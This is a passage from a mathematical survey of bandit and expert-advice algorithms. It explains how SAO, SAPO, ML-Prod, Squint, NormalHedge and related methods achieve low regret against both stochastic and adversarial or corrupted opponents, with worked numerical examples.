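When a check fails, the learner loses at most one more unit in that round and then switches to Exp3.P, which has regret of order $\sqrt T$ over the remaining rounds. The total regret is at most the sum of the regret before and after the switch, because no single arm can earn more over the whole game than the total earned by the best arm before the switch and the best arm after it.

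A stochastic opponent passes all the checks with high probability. Exploration then lasts on the order of $(C/\Delta)^2$ rounds, and the pseudo-regret is of order $\log^3 T/\Delta$. The version for $K$ arms drops arms one at a time and also handles adaptive adversaries. Its regret is of order $K\log K\log^2 T/\Delta$ in the stochastic case and $\log K\log^{3/2}T\,\sqrt{KT}$ in the adversarial case.

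### How long SAO has to explore

The threshold for ending exploration is $24C/\sqrt t = 288\ln T/\sqrt t$. Even with a gap of 1, the largest possible, exploration can't end before about $(288\ln T)^2$ rounds, so $T$ must exceed roughly 24 million for exploration to end before the game does. With a gap of 0.2, $T$ must exceed about 880 million.

In a shorter game, the algorithm tosses a coin in every round. Over 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.2, this gives a pseudo-regret of 1,000, compared with upper bounds of 369 for UCB1 and 167 for Exp3.

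The $K$-arm version has a lower threshold. With two arms and the parameters used for its bounds on expected regret, it can drop the worse arm in a game of about 10,800 rounds if the gap is 1, or about 370,000 rounds if the gap is 0.2. In the second case, choosing arms by coin toss has by then produced a regret of about 37,000, whereas Exp3's regret bound for a game of that length is about 1,000.

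Bubeck and Slivkins call their solution a theoretical proof of concept. They expect a practical algorithm would also have to handle cases between the two extremes, such as payoffs that are stochastic except during a few short intervals.

### Weak tests that add up

In the $K$-arm version of SAO, the learner plays a bad arm about $\log T/\Delta^2$ more times whenever the game doubles in length, so that each check is almost certain to be right. The length doubles about $\log T$ times, which explains the $\log^2 T$ in the regret. SAPO, the algorithm of Auer and Chiang, avoids the extra logarithm by using tests that are often wrong.

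SAPO classifies an arm as bad once its average is clearly below the lower confidence bound of the best arm. It then stores the arm's average $\tilde\mu$ and an estimated gap $\tilde\Delta$, and starts a series of test phases for that arm. The probability of playing the arm depends on the length of the phase, so that a full phase of any length includes about $1{,}300/\tilde\Delta^2$ plays of the arm.

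An alarm goes off if the arm's observed payoffs over some recent stretch of the phase exceed what $\tilde\mu$ predicts by a total of $130/\tilde\Delta$. After an alarm, the next phase is half as long, though never shorter than the first. If a phase ends without an alarm, the next is twice as long.

A stochastic arm sets off a false alarm in at most 21% of phases, and the test misses a harmful improvement at most 4% of the time. These rates don't fall as $T$ grows, so a single alarm is weak evidence against the stochastic assumption. SAPO switches to Exp3.P only after $15\ln(T/\delta)$ alarms on the same arm, rounded up, where $\delta$ is a failure probability chosen by the user. With a million rounds and $\delta = 1/T$, the switch takes 415 alarms. Each arm has at most 850 phases, so a stochastic arm would cause at most about 180 false alarms on average and is extremely unlikely to cause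 415. The number of phases is of order $\log T$ and each has a fixed expected number of plays, which gives a pseudo-regret of order $\log T/\Delta$ per arm.

If the arm really has become the best, the learner loses reward while waiting for 415 alarms, but the lead it gained over the arm while the arm was bad roughly covers these losses on average. A phase of length $L$ without an alarm typically adds most of $\tilde\Delta L$ to this lead. If the arm improves in the next phase, which has length $2L$, the learner's expected loss in that phase is at most about $0.42\,\tilde\Delta L$. The alarms then shorten the phases, and the limit falls to $0.21\,\tilde\Delta L$, $0.10\,\tilde\Delta L$ and so on, until the phases reach their minimum length. SAPO's adversarial guarantee is for pseudo-regret because the lead covers the losses on average.

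SAPO also switches to Exp3.P if the importance-weighted average of an arm not classed as bad leaves its earlier confidence interval, or if the learner's total reward is far below what the best lower confidence bound predicts. The second can happen when an arm looks nearly the best and then gets worse.

SAPO's constants are also large. SAPO must play an arm more than $57{,}600\ln(T/\delta)$ times before it can classify the arm as bad. With two arms and $\delta = 1/T$, the game must last roughly 3.5 million rounds for this to happen, even with a gap of 1.

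### Testing regret instead of payoffs

Drift in the payoffs does no harm if the same arm remains best. A test for constant means would still eventually raise an alarm, although the learner has no reason to change anything.

A learner can instead test whether an algorithm's regret is larger than its guarantee allows. It can't observe this regret directly, but it can run several algorithms and compare their payoffs. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2022) applies this test to a list of base algorithms ordered from simple to complex. Algorithm $i$ has a regret bound of about $R_i\sqrt t$, which holds only if the algorithm's assumptions do. In a linear bandit problem, for example, the algorithm might use only the first $d_i$ features, and its bound can fail if the other features affect the payoffs.

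In regret balancing, the learner follows algorithm $i$ in each round with probability $\rho_i$, proportional to $1/R_i^2$. With two algorithms and $R$ equal to 2 and 8, these probabilities are about 94% and 6%. If both bounds hold, the two algorithms contribute about the same regret, because the one with the larger $R$ makes far fewer choices.

Let $\tilde G_i$ be the importance-weighted estimate of what algorithm $i$'s choices would have earned over all $t$ rounds, and let $D_i$ be the width of its confidence interval. For each pair with $i < j$, the learner checks whether

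$$\tilde G_j > \tilde G_i + D_i + D_j + R_i\sqrt{\frac{t}{\rho_i}\ln\frac t\delta}.$$

If algorithm $j$ is further ahead of algorithm $i$ than chance and algorithm $i$'s permitted regret can explain, the learner drops algorithm $i$ and all simpler ones, then restarts with the rest.

This reasoning works against a stochastic opponent, because no algorithm can do much better than the best fixed policy. Against an adversary, algorithm $j$ may change arms at the right time and beat every fixed policy. Algorithm $i$ could then fail the test even though its regret is within its bound, which would leave the learner with needlessly complex algorithms.

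To prevent this, Pacchiano and colleagues give each algorithm extra actions that copy the choices of the more complex ones. An algorithm's regret bound then also limits how far it can fall behind them, so an algorithm whose bound holds fails the test only with low probability. Not knowing which algorithm is adequate increases the regret. If each dimension on the list is double the previous one and $d$ is the smallest adequate dimension, the regret is of order $d^2\sqrt T$ instead of $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the length of the list.

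Regret balancing alone gives a $\sqrt T$ rate, so Pacchiano and colleagues add an exploitation phase like SAO's to get logarithmic regret against stochastic opponents. A policy that the learner has chosen in at least three quarters of the rounds becomes the candidate for the best one. The learner compares its most complex algorithm with a copy that can't use the candidate, and the difference in their payoffs estimates the gap between the candidate and the next-best policy. Once the gap is clear, the learner plays the candidate in all but a fraction of rounds that shrinks like $1/t$. If the gap later appears to fall below half its estimated size, the learner goes back to regret balancing for the rest of the game.

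Tests based on regret bounds can be very slow, since these bounds usually allow much more regret than an algorithm has in practice. MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021) applies a similar test to environments that change over time and restarts its base algorithm when the test fails. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) shows that MASTER's detection is ineffective in games of up to at least 1.24 billion rounds, so in practice MASTER restarts at random.

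### Change detection

Recent work on bandits that change over time more often uses statistical tests designed to detect changes quickly. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, who also report that an error invalidates MASTER's published proof, combine three parts in a method called DAL:

- a bandit algorithm for stochastic opponents, such as a version of UCB
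- a schedule of forced plays, which makes the learner try every monitored arm at regular intervals
- a detector that looks for a change in each monitored arm's mean and, on finding one, restarts the bandit algorithm and clears all the data

One of the detectors is a generalised likelihood ratio test. Suppose it has $n$ payoffs from an arm. For each possible split into the first $k$ and the last $n-k$, it calculates

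$$k\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:k},\hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n}),$$

where the $\hat\mu$ are averages over the payoffs indicated and kl is the relative entropy between distributions with those means. This measures how much better two separate means fit the data than one. The alarm goes off if the result for any split reaches $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta_F)$, where $\delta_F$ is the target for the false-alarm probability. DAL's experiments use $\delta_F = 1/\sqrt T$.

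In Auer and Chiang's construction, one arm's probability of paying 1 rises from 3/8 to 5/8. With a million rounds, $\delta_F$ is 1/1,000. If the learner has played the arm equally often before and after the change, and the payoffs are typical, the detector needs about 260 plays from each period to raise the alarm. A learner with a pseudo-regret of 15 plays this arm only about 120 times in the whole game, so it can't use the detector without accepting more regret.

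*Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) defines the detector's task as minimising latency while keeping false alarms rare. Latency is the delay that the detector exceeds only with a small chosen probability. The detectors in DAL need on the order of $\log T$ observations, and more when the change is small compared with the noise.

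*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) shows that the total regret then has three parts: the losses before each alarm, the losses from the forced plays, and the regret of the bandit algorithm between changes. In the proof, the bandit algorithm's data exclude the forced plays, so its usual regret bound still applies. For ordinary bandits with $N$ changes, the total regret against the best arm in each round is of order $\sqrt{NKT}$ up to logarithmic factors.

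The guarantee requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the detector to collect data before and after each one. An adversary can avoid detection by violating either condition.

DAL misses many changes even without an adversary. In one experiment with linear bandits, which used only the forced plays for detection, it found on average 5.1 of 9.3 changes in games of 50,000 rounds, with a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. In games of a million rounds, it found 13.1 of 15.7, with a mean delay of 7,482. When Gerogiannis and colleagues made the learner give more of its forced plays to the arms with the strongest evidence of change, the mean delays fell to 1,030 and 3,288. Regret hardly changed in the shorter games but fell by about 13% in the longer ones.

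### What false alarms and late alarms cost

The learner has to decide how often to test an arm that looks bad. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, works out the best trade-off for a simple case without noise. Arm 1 always pays 1/2, and arm 2 pays $1/2 - g$ but may rise to $1/2 + g$ at an unknown time. If the learner tests arm 2 with probability $p$ per round, its expected regret is $gpT$ if nothing changes. If arm 2 improves, the regret against the best arm in each round is at most $gpT + g/p$, because the learner takes about $1/p$ rounds to notice. With $g = 1/8$ and a million rounds, this gives:

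| Chance of testing arm 2 per round | Regret if nothing changes | Most regret if arm 2 improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% | 1 | 15,626 |
| 0.012% | 15 | 1,057 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 250 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 1,263 |

Zhang proves that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor, even if it is given all the possible payoffs in advance. Here, testing more than 0.1% of the time loses more payoff than it saves by reducing the delay.

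Noise increases the regret from testing, since one play no longer reveals the change. If the detector needs 260 plays, as in the example with probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8, the two sources of regret are equal when the learner tests arm 2 in about 1.6% of rounds. Testing then adds about 2,000 to the learner's regret over the whole game, and a change adds about another 2,000 before the alarm.

The regret that a false alarm adds depends on what the learner does next. SAO and SAPO switch permanently to Exp3.P. As a rough guide, Exp3's regret bound for two arms and a million rounds is 1,665, while a good stochastic algorithm has regret of about 35 when the gap is 0.2. An early false alarm could therefore add about 1,600 to the regret. With the same gap, an alarm that comes 8,000 rounds late adds just as much, and a longer delay adds more.

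If the learner restarts a stochastic algorithm after an alarm instead of switching permanently to Exp3.P, a false alarm adds only about another 35 to its regret, plus the effect of losing the detector's data. The learner can then use a more sensitive detector, which makes restarting attractive when the opponent changes for reasons unrelated to the learner. But an opponent that knows the detector can set off alarms on purpose, and the learner incurs more regret each time it relearns. A permanent switch to Exp3.P limits this to one alarm, and algorithms that need no test avoid the problem.

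## Second-order regret bounds when every payoff is seen

SAO and SAPO need a test for when to change algorithms. A learner with full information doesn't need one, because a single algorithm can have very low regret against a stochastic opponent and still keep the $\sqrt T$ guarantee against an adversary. Auer and Chiang's construction doesn't work here, because the learner sees arm 2's payoffs even while it plays arm 1.

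Research on learning with full information usually calls the arms "experts" and works with losses between 0 and 1. In round $t$ the learner plays arm $i$ with probability $p_{i,t}$. Its expected loss, and the amount by which this exceeds the loss of arm $i$, are

$$\hat\ell_t = \sum_j p_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}, \qquad r_{i,t} = \hat\ell_t - \ell_{i,t}.$$

The regret against arm $i$ is $R_i = \sum_t r_{i,t}$. (This leaves out the luck of the learner's own draws, which averages to zero.)

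### Three bounds on regret

With full information, the best possible guarantee against all opponents is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. A first-order bound replaces $T$ with the total loss of the best arm. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven, 2014) replaces $T$ with the sum of squares $V_i = \sum_t r_{i,t}^2$.

Suppose a stochastic opponent in the running game plays column A with probability 0.75. Leaving out constants, the bounds over 10,000 rounds are:

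| Bound | Grows with | In this game |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ | the number of rounds | 83 |
| $\sqrt{L_1\ln K}$ | arm 1's total loss, about 3,500 | 49 |
| $\sqrt{V_1\ln K}$ | squared excess losses, at most 1,600 | at most 33 |

The last figure is pessimistic. The two arms' losses always differ by 0.4, so $r_{1,t}$ is plus or minus 0.4 times the probability of playing arm 2. Once the learner nearly always plays arm 1, its loss is almost the same as arm 1's and $V_1$ almost stops growing, while arm 1's total loss still grows by about 0.35 per round.

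Adding the same amount to every arm's loss doesn't change $V_i$ either, but it raises a first-order bound. Gaillard and colleagues show that their bound also implies an improved first-order bound, which counts only how much worse arm $i$ did than the learner in the rounds where it did worse.

### One learning rate per arm

The algorithm is ML-Prod, a version of an older method called Prod. Each arm has a weight $w_i$, which starts at $1/K$, and a learning rate $\eta_i$ of at most 1/2. In each round the learner does the following:

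1. Play arm $i$ with probability proportional to $\eta_i w_i$.
2. See all the losses and calculate $r_i$ for each arm.
3. Multiply $w_i$ by $1 + \eta_i r_i$.

Suppose the two arms have weights of 0.5 each and learning rates of 1/2 and 1/4. The learner plays arm 1 with probability 2/3. If the opponent plays column A, the arms' losses are 0.2 and 0.6, and the learner's expected loss is 1/3. Arm 1's weight then rises to 0.533 and arm 2's falls to 0.467.

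The weights still add up to 1, and this is the key to the proof. The total changes by $\sum_i \eta_i w_i r_i$, which is proportional to $\sum_i p_i r_i$, and that is zero because the learner's expected loss is the average of the arms' losses under $p$. No weight can therefore exceed 1. But arm $i$'s weight is a product of factors $1+\eta_i r_{i,t}$, so a large regret against arm $i$ would make it large. Since $\ln(1+x) \ge x - x^2$ for $x \ge -1/2$,

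$$0 \ge \ln w_{i,T} \ge -\ln K + \eta_i R_i - \eta_i^2 V_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_i \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta_i} + \eta_i V_i.$$

The best learning rate is $\sqrt{\ln K/V_i}$, if this is at most 1/2, and it gives $R_i \le 2\sqrt{V_i\ln K}$.

The learner doesn't know $V_i$ in advance. With one learning rate for all arms, it would have to follow the sum of squares for whichever arm is currently best, and this can go down when a different arm takes the lead. Standard tuning methods need a quantity that only grows. Each arm's own $V_i$ does only grow, so Gaillard and colleagues use

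$$\eta_{i,t} = \min\left\{\frac12,\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{1+V_{i,t}}}\right\},$$

where $V_{i,t}$ is the sum so far. When an arm's learning rate falls, the algorithm also raises its weight to the power $\eta_{i,t}/\eta_{i,t-1}$. The weights no longer add up to exactly 1, but their total grows so slowly that the bound increases only by a factor of order $\ln\ln T$.

### Why regret stays small against a stochastic opponent

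Let the best arm be better than every other arm by at least $\Delta$ on average, and let $q_t$ be the probability that the learner plays some other arm in round $t$. Two things follow:

- The learner's expected regret in the round is at least $\Delta q_t$.
- Its loss differs from the best arm's by at most $q_t$, so the squared excess loss is at most $q_t^2$, which is at most $q_t$.

Write $R$ for the expected regret against the best arm and $V$ for the expected sum of its squared excess losses. Adding up the rounds gives $V \le \sum_t \mathbb{E}[q_t] \le R/\Delta$. The second-order bound then becomes a bound on regret in terms of itself:

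$$R \le 2\sqrt{V\ln K} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{R\ln K}{\Delta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \le \frac{4\ln K}{\Delta}.$$

This is the simplest form of the self-bounding argument. Large regret would require the learner to play bad arms often, but the bound limits regret to the order of the square root of how often it plays them. With bandit feedback, similar arguments give regret of order $\log T$ for algorithms such as Tsallis-INF. When every payoff is seen, the bound depends on $T$ only through the $\ln\ln T$ term from tuning, because the learner doesn't have to keep playing bad arms to check on them.

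Against the stochastic opponent in the running game, the bound is even smaller. The average gap is 0.2 and the squared excess loss is at most $0.16\,q_t$, so $V \le 0.8R$. With both learning rates fixed at 1/2, $R \le 2\ln 2 + 0.4R$, so the expected regret is at most 2.3 however long the game lasts.

But a learning rate of 1/2 offers little protection against other opponents. The following table gives bounds for a million rounds. The first column of bounds assumes the stochastic opponent, and the second lets the opponent play any sequence of columns.

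| Learning rates | Stochastic opponent | Any opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/2 | 2.3 | 80,001 |
| Fixed at 0.0021 | 334 | 666 |
| Adaptive | 32 | 1,903 |

The smaller fixed rate is best in the worst case, but it slows learning when the opponent is harmless. The adaptive rates give good bounds in both columns, though their bound against all opponents is almost three times the best fixed rate's.

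### What happens when the opponent changes

The inequality $R_i \le \ln K/\eta_i + \eta_i V_i$ holds for every sequence of losses, including losses chosen by an adaptive adversary. The self-bounding argument uses the stochastic assumption only to show that $V_i$ is small. If the opponent turns adversarial, $V_i$ may grow faster, but it can't exceed $T$, so regret stays of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ up to the overhead of tuning, and the learner doesn't have to decide whether the opponent has changed.

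In the earlier example with arms A and B, explore-then-commit had a regret of 812.5 over 10,000 rounds. Arm A always pays 0.5 and arm B pays 0 or 1, so each squared excess loss against arm B is at most 0.25, and the total over all rounds is at most 2,500. With full information and a learning rate set for $V_B = 2{,}500$, the regret bound is 83.

A learner may also want low regret over part of the game, such as the period after a change. Gaillard and colleagues let each expert report a confidence from 0 to 1 in each round. An expert with confidence 0 is inactive, and the algorithm assigns it the learner's loss, which leaves the regret against it unchanged. The bound for an expert active in $n$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{n\ln K}$. A first-order bound wouldn't give this, because an inactive expert would keep accumulating the learner's losses.

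In the running game, the learner could use 22 experts. Two of them recommend arm 1 and arm 2 throughout, and the other 20 each recommend one arm in a single block of 1,000 rounds. The learner needs different learning rates for them, about 0.044 for the two permanent experts and 0.14 for the others. Its regret is then at most about 141 over 10,000 rounds and about 44 within any block. Against the opponent who changes its mix after 4,000 rounds, playing the better arm in each block would earn 5,900 on average. The learner is therefore guaranteed an average of about 5,455, compared with about 5,100 for a learner that simply responds to all past frequencies.

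### Corruption budgets

An opponent can also be stochastic most of the time and interfere occasionally. In the corruption model, a fixed distribution generates each round's losses, and an adversary then changes them. Let $c_t$ be the largest change to any arm's loss in round $t$. The sum of the $c_t$ is at most the corruption budget $C$. A stochastic opponent has $C = 0$, and with $C = T$ the adversary can choose every loss.

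Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, extends the self-bounding argument to this model. A change of $c_t$ alters the difference between two arms by at most $2c_t$. If $S$ is the expected number of times the learner plays an arm other than the originally best one, then $R \ge \Delta S - 2C$. Since $V$ is still at most $S$, a bound of $a\sqrt{V\ln K}$ gives

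$$R \le a\sqrt{\frac{(R+2C)\ln K}{\Delta}} \le a\sqrt{\frac{R\ln K}{\Delta}} + a\sqrt{\frac{2C\ln K}{\Delta}}.$$

The first term on the right is at most $R/2 + a^2\ln K/(2\Delta)$. Moving $R/2$ to the left gives regret of order

$$\frac{\ln K}{\Delta} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln K}{\Delta}}.$$

With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 1,000, the two terms are about 23 and 152, while the worst-case bound $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ is about 1,500 for a million rounds. These figures omit constants. For one algorithm Ito analyses, a version of exponential weights that adapts to the variance of the losses, the full bounds are about 984 and 6,075.

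The learner does not need to know $C$ or $\Delta$. The corruption bound is smaller than the worst-case bound until $C$ reaches about $\Delta T$, which is 100,000 in this example. Even a large change in the opponent's behaviour can count as limited corruption if it affects only a small part of the game. In the example with arms A and B, if the last 8,000 rounds are treated as normal and the first 2,000 as corrupted, the gap is 0.125 and $C$ is 500. The bound is then about 58 without constants, compared with 83 for the worst case.

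An algorithm can achieve this rate without tracking squared excess losses. Ito proves this for Hedge, the standard exponential-weights algorithm, with a learning rate of $\sqrt{8\ln K/t}$, though the constants are larger. In the example with ten arms, Hedge's corruption bound is about 3,820, which is worse than its worst-case bound of 2,146.

### How an adversary should spend its budget

Ito proves that no learner can improve on the corruption bound by more than a constant factor, except where the worst-case bound is already smaller. The adversary in the proof makes the learner take longer to find the best arm by narrowing the gap between arms, rather than by making a bad arm look good.

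With the same ten arms and budget of 1,000, the adversary uses about 850 of its budget to reduce the gap from 0.1 to about 0.015 for the first 10,000 rounds. Finding the best arm with a gap of 0.015 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, during which the learner loses up to 0.015 per round, or about 150 in total. The losses in every round still come from a distribution with the same best arm, so they would look stochastic to a learner who didn't know the true gap.

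The size of the loss depends on how we define regret. Ito uses the altered losses for both the learner and the comparison arm, which makes sense if the alterations change the losses the learner actually incurs. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, use the original losses, which makes sense if the adversary only falsifies what the learner sees. With their definition, the best possible bound is of order $\ln K/\Delta + C$, or about 1,023 in the example.

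Suppose the adversary uses its whole budget to hide the gap completely for 10,000 rounds. All ten arms then look the same, so the learner can only guess. If the nine worse arms are equally bad, its regret on the original losses averages 0.09 per round, or 900 in total. Its regret on the altered losses is zero because the arms are equally good under those losses.

The two kinds of regret differ by at most $2C$, so Ito's bound implies a bound of order $\ln K/\Delta + C$ for the original losses, but that bound doesn't imply Ito's. Ito's result is also the first theoretical evidence that these algorithms resist corruption better than follow-the-leader does.

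### Squint

ML-Prod calculates one learning rate for each arm. Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, avoid choosing a rate by averaging over all rates between 0 and 1/2. Their algorithm, Squint, plays arm $i$ with probability proportional to

$$\int_0^{1/2} e^{\eta R_i - \eta^2 V_i}\,d\eta,$$

where $R_i$ and $V_i$ are the sums so far. If the data favour a particular learning rate for an arm, that rate contributes most of the integral. The integral has a closed formula, so each round takes about as much computation as ordinary exponential weights.

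The proof resembles ML-Prod's. Squint keeps

$$\sum_i \int_0^{1/2} \frac{e^{\eta R_i - \eta^2 V_i} - 1}{\eta}\,d\eta$$

from ever rising above its starting value of zero. A new round multiplies each exponential by $e^{\eta r_i - \eta^2 r_i^2}$, which is at most $1 + \eta r_i$. The increase in the sum is therefore at most $\sum_i r_i \int e^{\eta R_i - \eta^2 V_i}\,d\eta$, and Squint's probabilities make this zero. The exponential for arm $i$ is largest at $\eta = R_i/(2V_i)$, where it equals $e^{R_i^2/(4V_i)}$. If this can't be much larger than $K$, then $R_i$ can't be much larger than $2\sqrt{V_i\ln K}$.

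The $1/\eta$ in the sum gives equal weight to every doubling of the learning rate, so rates near the best one get reasonable weight wherever it is. This adds only $\ln\ln T$ to the $\ln K$ inside the square root, or about 2.6 for a million rounds. Giving every rate equal weight would instead add about $\ln V_i$.

Squint also has lower regret when many arms are good, which often happens when the arms are slight variations of one strategy. Its quantile bound compares the learner with the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of the arms and replaces $\ln K$ with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If 100 of 1,000 arms are good, the logarithm falls from 6.9 to 2.3. With the constants and the added regret from learning the rate, the main term of the bound over a million rounds falls from about $7.6\sqrt V$ to $5.9\sqrt V$, where $V$ is now the average over the good arms. The learner doesn't need to know how many arms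 are good, because the bound holds for every $\varepsilon$ at once.

### NormalHedge

Squint's bound has a separate sum of squares for each arm. In 2016 Freund asked whether an algorithm could have a quantile bound with a single sum for all arms. Each round would add the variance of the arms' losses, weighted by the learner's own probabilities. Marinov and Zimmert proved in 2021 that this is impossible. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar bound is possible with different weights.

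NormalHedge is an older algorithm with no learning rate. The new version gives each arm a score of

$$\phi(x,\tau) = \tau^{-1/2}e^{x^2/(2\tau)},$$

where $x$ is the regret against the arm, or zero if that regret is negative. The learner plays each arm with probability proportional to the slope of $\phi$ in $x$. After seeing the losses, it increases $\tau$ just enough to bring the total score back to its previous value. The variable $\tau$ works like a clock that stands still in rounds when all arms have the same loss and moves faster when their losses differ a lot.

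Freund and colleagues prove that each increase in $\tau$ is at most twice a weighted average of the squared excess losses, with weights proportional to the second derivative of $\phi$. If $V$ is the sum of these averages and $\tau_0$ is the starting value of $\tau$, the regret against the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of the arms is at most

$$\sqrt{(\tau_0 + 2V)\bigl(\ln(\tau_0+2V) + 2\ln(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)}.$$

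The starting value is $512e^2\ln K$, or about 8,700 for ten arms. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 345 even if $V$ is zero. Freund and colleagues report a later improvement to order $\sqrt{(V+\ln K)\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, with a matching lower bound.

This $V$ has a drawback against a stochastic opponent. If arm 1 loses 0 and every other arm loses 1 in each round, the learner plays only arm 1 after the first round. The sum of squares against arm 1 then stops growing, and the self-bounding argument works. But the sum in NormalHedge's bound keeps growing linearly, because the second derivative of $\phi$ is positive even for arms the learner never plays. Freund and colleagues give a refined version of $V$ that leaves out arms while they are behind, and it stops growing in this example.

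NormalHedge can react faster than Squint when the best arm changes. In one test, arm 1 loses nothing for 20 rounds while arm 2 loses 0.25 per round on average. For the next 40 rounds, arm 1 loses 1 per round and arm 2 loses nothing. NormalHedge plays only arm 2 from round 27 on, two rounds after the arms' total losses become equal. Adding 99 copies of arm 1 doesn't delay the switch. Squint switches later even without the copies, and adding them delays the switch further because the copies start with almost all the weight.

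*A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (Luo, 2026) gives Squint a similar single shared $V$. The bound has the same form as the original, with the small $\ln\ln T$ term and no large starting value. Each round's addition to $V$ depends on weights that depend on the new $V$, so the learner has to find the new $V$ by binary search. Neither the original Squint bound nor the new one is always smaller.

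### Treating a wrong model as corruption

Corruption budgets can also help a learner whose model is wrong. In the linear bandits of Liu, Yin and Wang, the model's error on each arm is at most $\rho$ times that arm's gap. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Tajdini and colleagues, 2024) shows that an algorithm designed for corruption can handle such errors. In this setting, the learner sees only the payoff of the arm it plays.

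The reduction treats the linear model as the truth and the model's errors as corruption. The total corruption is the sum of the errors on the arms the learner plays. Each error is at most $\rho$ times the learner's loss from playing that arm, so $C \le \rho R$. Suppose the algorithm's regret under the linear model is at most $c_1\sqrt T + c_2 C$. The true regret $R$ exceeds this by at most another $\rho R$, so for $\rho \le 1/2$ it is at most twice as large:

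$$R \le 2c_1\sqrt T + 2c_2\rho R.$$

If $\rho \le 1/(4c_2)$ as well, the last term is at most $R/2$ and the regret is at most $4c_1\sqrt T$. This sketch assumes the algorithm has a suitable corruption budget. The full theorem handles that with slightly larger constants, and the learner doesn't need to know $\rho$.

This is another self-bounding argument. A learner that rarely plays bad arms rarely encounters the model's large errors, so it faces little corruption.

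In a linear bandit problem with $d$ features, $c_2$ is of order $d$, so the reduction needs $\rho$ to be below about $1/d$. Liu, Tajdini and colleagues also give a specialised algorithm that works for $\rho$ up to about $1/\sqrt d$, and prove that sublinear regret is impossible when $\rho$ is much larger. With 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two limits are 0.01 and 0.1. For an arm whose payoff is 0.5 below the best arm's, the model could be off by 0.005 or 0.05. The reduction is more general and gives the first such guarantees for reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions affect the situations it faces later.

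The corruption term here is linear in $C$ because we measure regret with the uncorrupted payoffs, as in the work of Amir, Attias and colleagues. If $C$ includes only the errors on the arms the learner plays, the best possible corruption term is of order $dC$. If $C$ includes the largest error on any arm in each round, a randomised learner can reduce the term to $\sqrt d\,C$. A deterministic learner can't, because the adversary can predict its choice and corrupt that arm.

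### Between random and adversarial convex losses

The $\ln K/\Delta$ bounds require a finite list of arms with a clear best one. In convex optimisation, the learner instead chooses a point from a continuous set, such as a way to divide a budget. The loss is a convex function of that point, and the learner sees its slope (gradient) there. There may be no gap $\Delta$, because points arbitrarily close to the best one are almost as good.

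Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2022), in *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, let the opponent choose a new distribution of losses in every round. They measure its behaviour by two quantities:

- $\bar\sigma$ is the typical random variation of the gradient around its mean within a round.
- $\bar\Sigma$ is the typical change in the mean gradient from one round to the next.

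Both are root mean squares over the game. If $D$ is the diameter of the learner's set, the expected regret is of order

$$D(\bar\sigma + \bar\Sigma)\sqrt T,$$

plus terms that don't grow with $T$. A fixed distribution has $\bar\Sigma = 0$, and an opponent that chooses its losses without randomness has $\bar\sigma = 0$. The algorithm guesses that the next gradient will be the same as the last one, and adjusts its step size according to how wrong these guesses have been. The guarantee requires the mean gradient to vary smoothly from point to point. Sachs and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the main term by more than a constant factor.

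An opponent that changes only once adds little to the bound. With $D = 1$ and a million rounds, $\bar\Sigma\sqrt T$ is 1 if the mean gradient changes by 1 once, compared with 1,000 if it changes by 1 in every round. Random noise with $\bar\sigma = 0.1$ adds 100 in either case.

Sachs and colleagues show that corruption can again add only a term of order $\sqrt C$ in convex optimisation, which answers a question Ito had asked. If gradients have length at most $G$ and the adversary changes them by at most $C$ in total, the regret is of order $D\bar\sigma\sqrt T + D\sqrt{GC}$. With $D = G = 1$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the second term is about 32.

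The bound is much worse when the opponent alternates between two distributions. The mean gradient then changes in every round, so $\bar\Sigma$ is large even though the pattern is regular. Sachs and colleagues point out that using the gradient from two rounds earlier as the guess for the current one would solve this, but the learner would have to know that the opponent alternates.

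## Bandit algorithms that need no test

With bandit feedback, too, a single algorithm can have regret near $\log T$ against a stochastic opponent and near $\sqrt T$ against an adversary without testing which one it faces. The standard example is Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018). Like Exp3, it adds up importance-weighted losses and chooses actions at random, but it uses a different formula to turn the totals into probabilities.

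Audibert and Bubeck had already used the formula in 2009 to remove a factor of $\sqrt{\log K}$ from Exp3's bound against adversaries. In a 2019 blog post, *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck describes the later discovery as a total surprise, because nothing in the algorithm refers to stochastic opponents.

### The procedure

Let $\hat L_i$ be the total estimated loss of arm $i$ so far. In round $t$ the learner does the following:

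1. Find the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that minimise
$$\sum_i p_i \hat L_i - \frac{2}{\eta_t}\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt t}.$$
2. Draw an arm from these probabilities and observe its loss.
3. Divide the loss by the probability of that arm and add the result to the arm's total.

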